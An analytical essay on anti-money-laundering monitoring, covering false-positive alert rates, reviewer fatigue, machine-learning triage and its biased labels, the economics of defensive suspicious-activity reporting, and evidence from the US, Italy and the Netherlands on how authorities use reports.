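Many papers and sales brochures state that 95% of alerts are false positives. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) attributes the figure to "some statistics". An influential version appeared in Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence's *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states* (2018). Its author, a director at a consultancy that advises banks on monitoring, wrote that banks close over 95% of alerts as false positives in the first phase of review and that about 98% of alerts never lead to a suspicious activity report. He named no source for either number.

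The complaint is older than Redhead's column. Furst (2017) wrote of a "false positive alerts plague" in a guest post for the software vendor DataVisor. The oldest source in Redhead's list of industry estimates is a 2010 paper by the consultancy PwC on how to adjust monitoring systems. The origin of the figure remains unclear, and the firms that spread it sold advice or software.

The number is nonetheless plausible, because it lies at the top of Redhead's range and the 2017 count implies that about 96% of alerts did not become reports. It is best treated as a rough figure for large banks with rule-based systems, since EY's figures alone vary seventyfold between business lines.

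Some in the industry think the complaint about false positives is overdone. Datos Insights argues that a high rate of false positives follows from a low tolerance for missed crime. Fraud departments plan for some losses, so they can accept more misses and raise fewer alerts. Sanctions teams try to miss nobody and may accept a false positive rate of 99.5%. The firm adds that reviewing false alarms helps train new investigators and sometimes reveals that a customer has moved or retired. These benefits are real, but a bank is unlikely to pay for hundreds of thousands of reviews just to get them.

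### What overload does to reviewers

Researchers have tested whether frequent false alerts cause alarm fatigue, a loss of attention or trust in the people who read them. Earlier experiments reviewed in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* found that people follow alarms about as often as they believe the alarms are right. When people cannot check the alarms, they tend to save effort by accepting them all or ignoring them all.

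In the paper's own experiment, 52 volunteers played the role of junior security analysts. They were recruited through a university's computing courses, mailing lists and security office. Each alarm concerned a user who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time, and the volunteers had to pass it to a senior analyst or dismiss it. One group saw 25 true alarms and 25 false ones. The other saw 7 true and 43 false, so 86% were false. Participants were not told how reliable the system was or whether their answers were correct. The researchers dropped one participant who failed an attention check.

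| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Passed-on alarms that were true | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The second group took about 40% longer, and two-thirds of the alarms that a typical member passed on were false. The share of passed-on alarms that were true was lower than in the first group mostly because fewer of the alarms the second group received were true, not because its members had worse judgement. Suppose everyone in both groups passes on 80% of true alarms and 25% of false ones. Then 76% of the alarms passed on will be true in the first group and 34% in the second. The two groups also made nearly the same share of correct decisions.

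The experiment therefore gives good evidence that false alarms slow people down, but weak evidence that they make people worse at the job. It also means that human review does not remove the base-rate problem, because when true cases are rare, many of the cases an analyst sends to a more senior colleague will still be false alarms. One participant admitted to passing on many doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

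A one-hour test with 50 alarms is less demanding than a bank analyst's work. The analyst may review alerts for years, and far fewer than one in seven may concern a crime.

#### Missing what is rare

The second possible harm is that people overlook things they seldom find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching for a target missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the trials and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners make the same mistake.

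*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

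Inattention also plays a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention.

These results may not carry over fully to banks, where analysts read and weigh files rather than scan pictures. Analysts also seldom learn whether a customer they cleared was a criminal. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, because they kept hearing that "nothing there" was the correct answer. In some classification experiments without feedback, people did the opposite and widened their idea of a target as real ones became rare. An analyst who sees little laundering might likewise start to find ordinary payments suspicious.

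Research suggests that analysts lean towards suspicion when judging possible money laundering. In *An exploratory examination of anti-money laundering risk assessment*, both experts and novices were overconfident and preferred a false positive to a missed crime. The novices got slightly more cases right. The published summary does not compare common with rare crime, so it does not show how rarity affects a bank's reviewers. Nobody has yet shown how much real laundering analysts overlook because they are used to false alarms.

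Reviewers' habits are hard to change. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced delays. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short periods with many targets and immediate feedback. A bank could imitate this by mixing known laundering cases into analysts' work. But the method also increased false alarms in the laboratory, and banks already have many of them.

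#### Backlogs

Even a perfectly attentive analyst can review only a limited number of alerts in a day. If a bank raises 1,000 alerts each working day and its staff can clear 950, the backlog will reach 12,500 after 250 working days. A nurse's harmless transfer to her brother then waits in the same queue as a payment from a drug gang, and the bank may be unable to tell them apart until someone opens the files.

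Backlogs can also form suddenly. After a penalty, regulators often order a bank to re-examine old transactions, which can produce tens of thousands of additional alerts, according to Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence. Staff must review these alongside the new ones. Many banks hire outside consultants for the work, which can cost several times as much as the fine. TD Bank had a backlog simply because it had too few people to review the alerts it already produced.

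### Whether machine learning solves the problem

In the example, a better model that cut the bank's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% without losing recall would save about 45,000 hours of review a month. It is hard to tell whether real models achieve anything like this, because banks keep customers' transactions confidential, which limits independent tests. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have built synthetic data sets to work around the problem.

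One of the best recent tests on real records comes from an insurer. Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026), in *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, used claims from Fremtind, one of Norway's largest insurers, where Goldar works. An insurance claim can serve to launder money if, for example, someone insures a stolen car, reports it damaged and collects a clean payout. The data ran from 2020 to 2025 and included:

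- 148 claims that the insurer had refused and reported to the authorities for suspected laundering
- 1,582 claims that it had judged fraudulent
- 1,800 claims that it had investigated for fraud without enough evidence for a police report
- about 2.5 million claims, from 850,000 customers, that it had never investigated

The researchers trained models on older claims and tested them on later ones. They measured what share of the reported laundering cases fell within the 2%, 4% and 6% of claims a model ranked most suspicious, then averaged the three results, giving the most weight to 4%. A random ranking would capture 4% of the cases. A model trained only on the laundering cases captured 53%. A model trained on every investigated claim, including fraud, captured 65%, probably because 148 laundering cases were too few to learn from. This second model also beat the insurer's existing rules, but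 the company did not disclose by how much.

That is a large improvement on chance, but most of the claims reviewers read would still be harmless. If 148 of 850,000 customers were laundering money and each customer had one claim, reviewing the top 4% would mean reading 34,000 claims to find about 96 laundering cases, or one in roughly 350. This is only an illustration, because the researchers removed some legitimate claims to balance the data over time. Reviewers would also find fraud cases among the same claims. But the insurer had previously investigated only 0.1% of claims, so reviewing 4% would mean looking at forty times as many, even if most reviews were brief.

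The study cannot show that a bank would do equally well. An insurer knows about a customer's products, premiums and earlier claims, and those features contributed most to the model's predictions. An insurer can also refuse a payout before the money leaves. A bank sees only its own part of a chain of payments that may run through several institutions, and as Redhead points out, privacy law makes it hard for them to share the rest.

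Synthetic tests also show a trade-off between workload and missed crime. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* reports that combining LightGBM, its strongest single model, with other models reduced alerts from 72 to 65, but also reduced correct alerts from 64 to 59. Five of the seven alerts eliminated were therefore correct. The paper warns that its numbers do not transfer to real platforms.

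On this evidence, machine learning can rank cases much better than chance and at least somewhat better than one company's rules. It can also reduce the hours needed to detect a given number of cases. But it has not made false alarms rare at a level of recall that a supervisor would probably accept.

### Labels from past reports

All of these comparisons depend on how past cases were labeled. Criminal convictions would be the ideal labels, but they are rare for laundering, so researchers usually train models to predict which cases a firm reported, as Goldar and colleagues explain. Studies of banks do this too.

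A hypothetical bank has 1,000 customers who launder money. Its rules flag large cash deposits, so it has caught and reported 150 launderers who use cash. The other 850 move money in small transfers between individuals, which no rule covers. The bank's training data therefore marks the 150 as suspicious and the 850 as clean. A model trained on this data will learn to recognise cash deposits, and may even learn to treat small transfers as a sign of innocence.

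A test that uses the same records won't reveal the mistake. A model that finds the 150 cash users will have a recall of 100% on the test, but its true recall will be 15%. Suppose a second model finds the same 150 and also 200 of the launderers who use small transfers. The test will count those 200 as false positives, so the bank will probably choose the first model.

*KONTOGRAPH* (2026) deliberately built this problem into a simulation of bank payments. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments received a confirmed label, and payments by criminals who varied their methods to avoid detection received one about half as often as the rest. The paper warns that its ranking of models is therefore based on biased labels. It also notes that some apparent false positives are unlabelled crimes, so the measured error is higher than the true error. Missing labels can make a good model look worse than it is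 and a model that copies old habits look better.

Real labels can also be wrong about reported cases. In one of the Norwegian cases, inspectors found a manipulated chassis number and traced the car's electronics to a vehicle reported stolen abroad. In another, a customer claimed about $90,000 for goods stolen in an apparently faked burglary. The investigator compared the customer's income and debts with the value of the goods but did not ask for bank statements. Both claims have the same label. According to public court records, none of the 148 reported claims has led to a prosecution for money laundering. The labels therefore remain unconfirmed, although this does not clear the customers, since prosecutors drop cases for many reasons.

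Experience does not guarantee good labels either. *The anti-money laundering risk assessment*, by Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues, examines how professionals judge laundering risk. According to Goldar and colleagues' summary, experienced professionals did no better than novices when measured against court outcomes.

Labels also change with a firm's priorities. At Fremtind, staff used the internal code for unproven fraud suspicions more often over the years. Goldar and colleagues worried that a model might simply learn which periods had more investigations, and adjusted the data to reduce that risk.

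A bank could look for hidden crime by reviewing a random sample of the payments its system had not flagged, but very few of those payments are criminal. In the example with 10 million payments, the system misses 100 criminal payments among about 9.9 million unflagged ones, or one in 99,000. Analysts would have to review 99,000 payments on average to find one, which at 30 minutes each would take almost as long as reviewing every alert. They would also have to recognise the crime. A bank can do better by sampling customers or products it has reason to worry about, but then it finds only the kinds of crime it already suspects.

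Vendors now sell AI agents that review alerts in place of analysts. Hawk's *Can Agentic AI Investigate AML Alerts With the Same Rigor as Experienced* describes a trial by a customer, Alviere, on alerts that analysts had already decided. The agent escalated every alert the analysts had confirmed and closed 98% of those they had called false positives. If the result holds elsewhere, such agents could clear most of a backlog. But the trial measured agreement with the analysts, so if the agent repeated their mistake of clearing a launderer, that counted as correct. The trial also excluded payments that had never raised an alert.

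Automating alert review may not reduce the number of reports. A practitioner named Richards told Thomson Reuters that AI agents will guarantee more suspicious activity reports, and "not necessarily better" ones. A bank with too few analysts has a reason to keep its alert thresholds high, and it loses that reason once software can read every alert and draft the report.

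## Why firms report too much

A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a launderer. But if it reports an innocent customer, it usually pays only for the staff time, because the report is confidential and supervisors do not fine banks for reporting lawful payments.

Let p be the probability that a payment is criminal, c the cost of filing a report, and F the expected fine if a criminal payment goes unreported. F allows for the chance that nobody ever finds out, so a 1% chance of a $100 million fine counts as $1 million. Staying silent costs the bank p × F on average, and reporting costs it c. The bank therefore saves money by reporting whenever

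p > c ÷ F

If a report costs $1,000 and the expected fine is $1 million, the threshold is 0.1%. If the expected fine rises to $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.01%.

Suppose the analyst in Dublin looks at the nurse's earlier transfers to her brother and puts the chance of laundering at one in 2,000. The bank would close the case under the smaller fine but report her under the larger one, even though the analyst's estimate is the same. This is defensive reporting, or reporting to avoid blame when the firm sees little sign of wrongdoing.

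By law, a bank that suspects a crime must report it, whatever the report costs. The formula matters for the many cases below that level of suspicion, where the law does not require a report but a cautious bank may file one anyway. It also explains why cheaper reporting could produce more reports. Software that cuts the cost of a report from $1,000 to $100 lowers the threshold for reporting as much as a tenfold increase in the fine would.

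### The "crying wolf" model

The formula shows why a bank might file a weak report, but not why this would do any harm. The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled the effect on the authorities who read the reports. His model follows a single payment through five steps:

1. The payment is either lawful or criminal, and criminal payments are the less common kind.
2. The bank can pay to monitor it. If it does, it sees a signal, high or low. Criminal payments are more likely to give a high signal, but the bank is never certain.
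3. The bank decides whether to report the payment.
4. The authority sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the authority uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

The authority needs the bank's judgement because fixed rules are too easy to avoid. A supervisor can easily check that banks report large cash transactions, but launderers split their deposits to stay below the limit. Suspicion depends on what the bank knows about the customer, and a bank cannot fit all of this into a short form. No one can later reconstruct exactly how suspicious a payment looked at the time. The authority therefore can't punish a bank for poor judgement as such, only for failing to report laundering that comes to light.

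Consistent with the model's logic, suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments, of which 100 are criminal (all figures here are invented). Its signal is right 90% of the time, so it is high for 90 criminal payments and 9,990 lawful ones. The chance of crime is about 0.9% for a payment with a high signal and 0.011% for one with a low signal. Monitoring costs $1 per payment, a report costs $1,000, and the authority has time for 1,000 investigations.

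| Expected fine per missed launderer | Reporting threshold (c ÷ F) | Payments reported | Launderers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2% | 0 | 1 |
| $1 million | 0.1% | 10,080 | 8 |
| $10 million | 0.01% | 100,000 | 1 |

With an expected fine of $50,000, the bank does not monitor. Monitoring and reporting the payments with a high signal would cost it about $10.2 million and save only $4.5 million in fines. The authority then has to pick payments to investigate at random, and it finds one launderer in 1,000 investigations.

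At $1 million, the bank monitors and reports every payment with a high signal. The authority investigates 900 reported payments and 100 unreported ones, and finds about eight launderers.

When the fine is $10 million, the bank also reports the payments with a low signal. These 89,920 extra reports cost it $89.9 million but save it $100 million in expected fines, because ten of the payments are criminal. The decision is rational for the bank, but it makes the reports useless because every payment now has one, and the authority is back to choosing at random.

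Takáts calls this rise and fall the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that raising a tax rate too far reduces revenue. In his model, very high fines leave society worse off than no fines, because banks pay for monitoring and reports that help nobody.

The model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because the complete collapse in the last row depends on two simplifications. The bank's signal has only two values, and the report contains no detail. In practice, suspicion varies in degree, so a higher fine would gradually lower the threshold for reporting and make reports less informative without making them worthless. Reports also include a written account of what the bank noticed, which the authority can use to prioritize strong cases.

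#### Lower fines and a reporting fee

Takáts first proposes lowering the fines. Economists often favour severe penalties for crimes that are hard to detect, because severity can make up for a low chance of punishment, but he argues that a bank in this system is an informant rather than a criminal, and that too much pressure distorts what an informant reports. He also suggests a "safe harbor", a period in which supervisors would promise not to fine banks with good reporting records.

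Takáts's second proposal is to charge banks a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $200 would raise the cost of a report to $1,200 and the reporting threshold at the highest fine to 0.012%. The bank would then stop reporting payments with a low signal, which have a 0.011% chance of being criminal, and would keep reporting the others. Takáts justifies the fee on the grounds that each extra report reduces the value of all the others. The government could return the money to banks as a group to avoid burdening the industry.

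The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. When the harm is greater, the authority investigates more and is more likely to discover what a bank missed. This raises the expected fine, so the official fine has to fall to keep the bank's incentives constant. On this reasoning, the tougher penalties that followed the Patriot Act of 2001 may have been a mistake.

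Both proposals require the authority to know which row of the table applies. Lower fines or a new fee would help in the last row but do harm in the first, where banks already report too little. A fee also makes good reports more expensive, and the authority would need to adjust it whenever banks' expectations about fines changed.

#### The American evidence

Takáts compared his predictions with US figures from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution for money laundering offences, including those paid by individuals and non-bank firms, rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN began fining firms for failing to file suspicious activity reports in 2002, and its fines grew from $0.1 million that year to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But federal money laundering prosecutions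 peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount laundered hardly changed.

In a 2005 passage that Takáts quotes, FinCEN itself worried that firms were filing more reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

This pattern fits the model, but other explanations are possible. Prosecutors may have changed their priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and reports can help investigations that end in charges other than laundering. The series covers one country for less than a decade. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers his proposals as suggestions for debate.

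### Tests in Italy

The Bank of Italy has much more detailed data. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, studied 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. Supervisors inspected 325 of them in that period, and 192 inspections led to disciplinary action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a fine.

Inspected banks filed an average of 22 reports a quarter before the inspection and 40 afterwards, but comparing only these figures would exaggerate the effect, since some of the increase could have happened anyway. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences method, subtracting the change at uninspected banks from the change at inspected ones to remove any trend common to both groups. In their preferred version, they also gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size,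 location and earlier reporting.

By this measure, an inspection raised a bank's reporting by about 18%, or 3.6 reports a quarter. If the banks had only been reporting more transactions they had little reason to suspect, the extra reports should have been low-risk. Italy's financial intelligence unit rates the risk in every report from 0 to 5. Reports rated 0 to 2 rose by about 1.6 a quarter and those rated 3 to 5 by about 1.7, so the share of high-risk reports did not change significantly.

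Disciplinary action accounted for most of the effect. Banks that supervisors inspected but did not discipline did not clearly change their reporting, which makes sense because they had just learned that their system was acceptable.

After an inspection, the banks rated a larger share of their reports as high-risk, but the intelligence unit did not. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have believed they were finding more serious cases, or may have wanted to look as if they were.

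This is the best evidence against a simple reading of Takáts, but it has limits. Supervisors did not choose banks at random, and matching can correct only for differences the researchers could measure. A high rating is also an official's opinion, not proof of a crime. All four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy, including its intelligence unit, so they were evaluating their own institution.

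#### Accuracy and deterrence

dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about Italian banks in 2009 to 2012. In 2009 Italy had moved from a rule-based system, in which banks applied criteria set by the authorities, to a risk-based one, in which they rely more on their own judgement. Legislators in Europe and the US hoped that this kind of change would reduce useless reports.

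The paper argues that the threshold that best deters crime is usually not the one with the fewest errors. A launderer compares his chance of being reported if he launders money with his chance if he stays honest, so deterrence depends on the gap between the two. Suppose a low threshold leads a bank to report 90% of criminal payments and 10% of lawful ones, a gap of 80 percentage points, while a high threshold leads it to report 60% and 1%, a gap of 59 points. The low threshold deters more, but if 100 of 10,000 payments are criminal, it produces 1,000 errors (10 missed crimes and 990 false reports), compared with 139 for the high threshold (40 missed crimes and 99 false reports).

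According to the study, Italian banks lowered their thresholds after 2009, which improved deterrence but reduced accuracy. Reports grew faster than banking activity. The intelligence unit dismissed 7.5% of the reports it analysed in 2008 and 20.7% in 2009. In 2011 it received so many that it left 37% of them unanalysed.

The dismissal rate then fell to 4% in 2011, lower than before the reform. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute the improvement to a new computer system at the intelligence unit. The new system could easily explain why the backlog shrank in 2012, but it is less clear why faster processing would reduce the share of worthless reports.

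The statistical evidence for the lower threshold is also weak. Nobody can observe a bank's threshold directly, so the researchers estimated it from the number of reports relative to recorded crime. A rise in reports therefore lowers the estimated threshold almost automatically. According to the paper's text, recorded laundering fell as the threshold rose, but the main regression table shows the opposite sign. No data on missed crimes exist, so the conclusion that banks missed fewer of them comes only from the theoretical model.

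### Fewer reports in the Netherlands

Dutch banks seemed to do what legislators elsewhere had hoped banks would do. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compares the Netherlands with the United States after both countries gave banks more discretion. In 2005 the Dutch authorities raised the threshold above which banks had to report certain transactions automatically from €10,000 to €15,000. They also told firms to report whenever they had reason to assume a link to money laundering or terrorist financing.

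Reports from all sectors except money transfer businesses fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. In 2007 banks filed 5,900 reports, and the Dutch intelligence unit judged 48% of them suspicious. Convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

Unger and van Waarden largely credit mild enforcement. The maximum fine for failing to report was €150,000, and few firms paid close to that. Prosecutors received 371 cases of non-reporting between 2002 and 2007 and settled three-quarters of them with fines of €175 to €11,250. American banks faced fines of tens of millions of dollars for missing a crime, and federal law was meant to shield them from lawsuits by customers they had reported.

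The Dutch figures are less clear than they look. Money transfer businesses, which the comparison leaves out, filed 88% of all Dutch reports in 2007, and total reports rose that year. Some of the fall among other firms must have come from the higher reporting limit. The 48% figure covers a single year, so it cannot show an improvement. The rise in convictions is more impressive, but the Netherlands had made money laundering a separate offence only in 2001, so convictions may have risen because prosecutors were getting used to the new law.

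The intelligence unit could also combine a report with police files, tax records, social security data and company registers, which Takáts's authority cannot do. A jewellery purchase that looked merely unusual to the seller became suspicious once the unit saw that the buyer had almost no income. Unger and van Waarden acknowledge that this involved a considerable loss of privacy.

They doubt that the United States could copy the Dutch approach by cutting its fines. American law relies heavily on severe penalties and litigation, whereas Dutch regulators preferred advice and negotiation and wrote the 2005 criteria with the industry's trade associations.

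Dutch enforcement has since become stricter. DNB, the Dutch central bank, later wrote that its legal powers had expanded over the years, that banks were working harder to comply, and that their reports of unusual transactions had "risen sharply". In September 2022, it argued that a more risk-based approach would reduce undesirable side effects (Hearst, 2022, *Dutch Central Bank calls for money laundering fight to be 'more focused'*). The increase fits the idea that pressure from supervisors leads banks to report more, but it doesn't show how many reports were useful.

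### What could reconcile the studies

A bank can file more reports because it looks harder, for example by monitoring a product it used to ignore, and then it should find strong cases as well as weak ones. It can also file more because it demands less evidence, and then most of the extra reports will be weak. Pressure from a supervisor can have both effects, and which effect is larger depends on how much the bank was already doing.

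Many of the Italian banks were probably doing little monitoring. Half of them operated in a single province, and the median number of reports was two a quarter. A reprimand could easily push such a bank from the first row of the table towards the second, where more pressure produces better information. A large American bank that already monitors most of its payments can't increase its monitoring as much, so a bigger fine is more likely to make it lower its threshold for reporting. On this reading, the Italian inspections and Takáts's American figures come from different parts of the same curve.

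The model fits the Dutch case less well. Fines there were so small that the model predicts banks would hardly monitor at all, yet nearly half of their reports seemed suspicious to the authorities. The model assumes that banks respond only to fines, so it leaves out the other reasons Dutch banks must have had to make an effort, such as their reputations or a good working relationship with officials.

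Weak reports also do more damage when the authority lacks the capacity to sort through them. In Italy in 2011, reports piled up unread, while the Dutch unit could quickly set weak ones aside by checking other databases.

Finally, the studies measure quality by prosecutions in the US, by official risk ratings and dismissals in Italy, and by convictions in the Netherlands. A report can do well on one measure and badly on another. The evidence that pressure increases reporting is fairly strong, but the evidence that it makes reports less useful overall is much weaker and depends on where a country starts.

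### How banks lower the threshold in practice

Few compliance officers calculate c ÷ F. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, explains in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* that banks report whenever a warning sign has triggered an alert and they cannot fully verify that the payment was legitimate. According to the statement, this practice has gradually lowered the threshold for filing.

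The practice reverses the legal test, which is whether the bank has reason to suspect the nurse. An analyst who follows the practice checks instead whether the bank can prove her innocence. If she paid her brother for a van and has no receipt, the bank might report her even though nothing about the payment seems wrong.

Banks also often feel they must show that new software would catch every case that led to a report under the old system, an expectation the industry calls "no SAR left behind". If some of the old reports were defensive, the new system has to reproduce them, and so does the one that replaces it. The Wolfsberg Group would accept losing some past cases if this helped a bank find more valuable ones.

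The group also criticises how banks measure success. Banks count how many warning signs their software covers, how many alerts it raises and how many alerts become reports. A bank can improve its ratio of reports to alerts by reporting weaker cases. The group would rather judge reports by feedback from the authorities who use them, but banks often receive little.

Its members would save money if supervisors expected less, and the statement contains no figures on how far thresholds have fallen. Still, large banks rarely admit that many of their reports protect the banks more than they help the police, and this admission matches what FinCEN observed in 2005.

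### US attempts to reduce needless reports

In October 2025 US regulators tried to remove some of the pressure. FinCEN (2025) and four other agencies published answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports:

- A transaction close to the $10,000 limit for cash reports does not require a suspicious activity report unless the bank has reason to suspect that the customer was trying to avoid the limit.
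- After filing a report, a bank does not have to carry out a separate review to see whether the activity has continued. FinCEN suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and many came to treat this as a duty to review.
- A bank that still chooses to follow the 90-day cycle has until day 150 after first detecting the activity to file its second report.
- A bank does not have to document a decision not to file. If it chooses to, a short statement will usually be enough.

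The last answer addresses the cost of documenting a decision not to file, which the simple formula leaves out. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* quotes a September 2025 speech in which Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley acknowledged the industry's complaint about the "increasingly onerous level of documentation" behind these decisions. If the record costs d, the threshold falls from c ÷ F to (c − d) ÷ F. Suppose a report costs $1,000, the record costs $600 and the expected fine is $1 million. The threshold is then 0.04%, so the bank would report the nurse, whose payment has a 0.05% chance of being criminal. Without the paperwork, the threshold returns to 0.1% and the bank closes her case. If the record costs as much as the report, the threshold falls to zero and the bank has no financial reason not to report everyone whose case it reviews.

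In FinCEN's press release, Hurley said reports should give law enforcement useful information without "overwhelming the system with noise". But the guidance states that it changes no legal requirement and creates no new supervisory expectations. It leaves fines for missed crime unchanged and adds no penalty for useless reports. A cautious bank may also keep documenting its decisions, since written reasons are its best defence if a customer it cleared turns out to be a criminal.

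A rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April would go further by giving firms more freedom to move resources towards higher-risk customers and activities. According to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), the rule would also reserve significant enforcement for serious or systemic failures in running a programme. This limit would not apply to firms that fail to set up a proper programme.

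In Takáts's terms, the proposal would lower the expected fine for an isolated miss. The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or just weaker. The rule's effect on defensive reporting will depend on whether banks believe it, because a compliance officer who decides not to report a customer today cannot know whether an examiner will later treat the omission as an isolated mistake or as part of a systemic failure.

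## What the authorities do with the reports

American financial firms filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025. Nobody knows how many of the extra 500,000 helped to catch a criminal, because investigators rarely record which reports helped.

The totals come from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. FinCEN keeps the reports in a database that 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies can search. Some agencies read SARs to find new cases, and others look up people they are already investigating. If the nurse's bank were American and had reported her transfer, the report might go unread until someone searched for her or her brother.

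Agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. The total shows that investigators want the data, but it doesn't separate searches that exposed crimes from those that found nothing.

### How many investigations begin with a report

The most detailed figures come from the criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. They cover every kind of filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, including the reports that banks must file on large cash transactions. Combining FinCEN's percentages gives separate estimates for SARs:

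| Tax agency investigations opened in fiscal 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Began with any Bank Secrecy Act filing | 11.7% |
| Began with a SAR | about 10.4% |
| Main subject had at least one filing of any kind | 88.6% |
| Main subject had at least one SAR | about 71% |
| Main subject had at least one cash report | 66.8% |

The two figures suggest that the reports lead investigators to only a minority of their cases but are used in nearly all of them. Critics of the reporting system quote the 11.7%, and its defenders quote the 88.6%.

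Suppose a former employee tells the agency that a restaurant owner is hiding income. An agent searches the database and finds one SAR and forty cash reports on the owner. The case counts towards the 88.6% but not the 11.7%, because it began with the tip. It is counted the same way whether the SAR led the agent to a secret bank account or added nothing to what she already knew.

The 11.7% therefore understates the reports' usefulness, since it leaves out cases where they supplied evidence later. The 88.6% probably overstates it, because firms file more than 20 million cash reports a year, and many owners of cash businesses will have some on file whether or not they cheat on their taxes. A fair test would compare the people under investigation with similar people who are not, but FinCEN gives no such comparison. Similarly, it reports a 98% conviction rate for cases with filings on the main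 subject but does not give the rate for cases without them.

Both percentages are shares of investigations, so neither measures what share of the reports is useful. If the agency opened 3,000 investigations in a year (an invented figure) and each began with a different SAR, the share of investigations that began with a SAR would be 100%, but 4,797,000 of the year's 4.8 million SARs would not have started an investigation there.

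Older figures give a rough idea of the trend. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that firms filed more than 2.3 million SARs in 2019, and that 13% of the tax agency's investigations in fiscal 2020 and 2021 began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing. The number of SARs has since doubled, while the share of investigations that begin with a filing has fallen to 11.7%. The "crying wolf" model would predict this if many of the extra reports were weak. But an agency with a fixed number of agents can open only so many cases, however good the leads are, and it may also be getting more leads from elsewhere.

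### The FBI figures and the user survey

In fiscal 2025 the FBI arrested 5,957 people linked to Bank Secrecy Act reports, and 2,795 such people were convicted. FinCEN does not give the FBI's total arrests or say how often a report led agents to the suspect, so these numbers have the same weakness as the tax agency's 88.6%. The share of active investigations linked to SARs or cash reports ranged from 15.1% in international terrorism to 47.6% in organised drug crime.

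Suspects in the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists appeared in about 20,000 SARs, equal to 0.4% of a year's filings. The share of SARs that are useful could be higher, because this count leaves out other FBI work and every other agency, or lower, because a SAR on a suspect may contribute nothing to the case.

FinCEN also surveyed people who search the database, and about 1,400 responded. Of those, 91% said the information was valuable for detecting and deterring crime, 90% said it helped them find new leads, and 86% said it had been used to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns in a footnote that response rates were below 80% and that it did not analyse how people who did not reply might differ. People who find the database useful are probably more likely to answer a survey about it.

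Even with a perfect response rate, the survey would not show how many of the reports are read, because its questions are about the database as a whole. An authority may find the database indispensable even if nobody has opened most of the reports in it.

The strongest evidence that reports help comes from individual cases. Agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions for FinCEN's annual awards, and these led to 96 convictions. Investigators had reviewed 16,172 reports, an average of 437 per case. The nominees are the best cases agencies could find, so they don't show how much the reports usually help.

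#### An outside assessment

The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, published its evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. FATF (2026) assessed the system as it stood during a visit in March. According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), the assessors rated the system's effectiveness high or substantial on nine of eleven outcomes and counted financial intelligence among its strengths.

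But they gave a low rating for information on who owns companies. The US planned a register covering about 32 million companies, but narrowed it to foreign ones, an estimated 11,667 a year. Investigators can still identify owners in complex cases, but must piece together scattered information and often cannot get it quickly.

This limits what a good SAR can achieve. Even if a bank correctly reports a shell company (one that exists mainly on paper), the investigator may struggle to find the person behind it. More monitoring by banks would not solve that problem. The Dutch intelligence unit could check reports against company registers, which may partly explain why it found so many of the reports useful.

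### Cash reports that nobody opens

Auditors have measured how often police open currency transaction reports, which firms must file on cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not they suspect the customer. A supermarket that deposits its weekend takings can trigger one every Monday.

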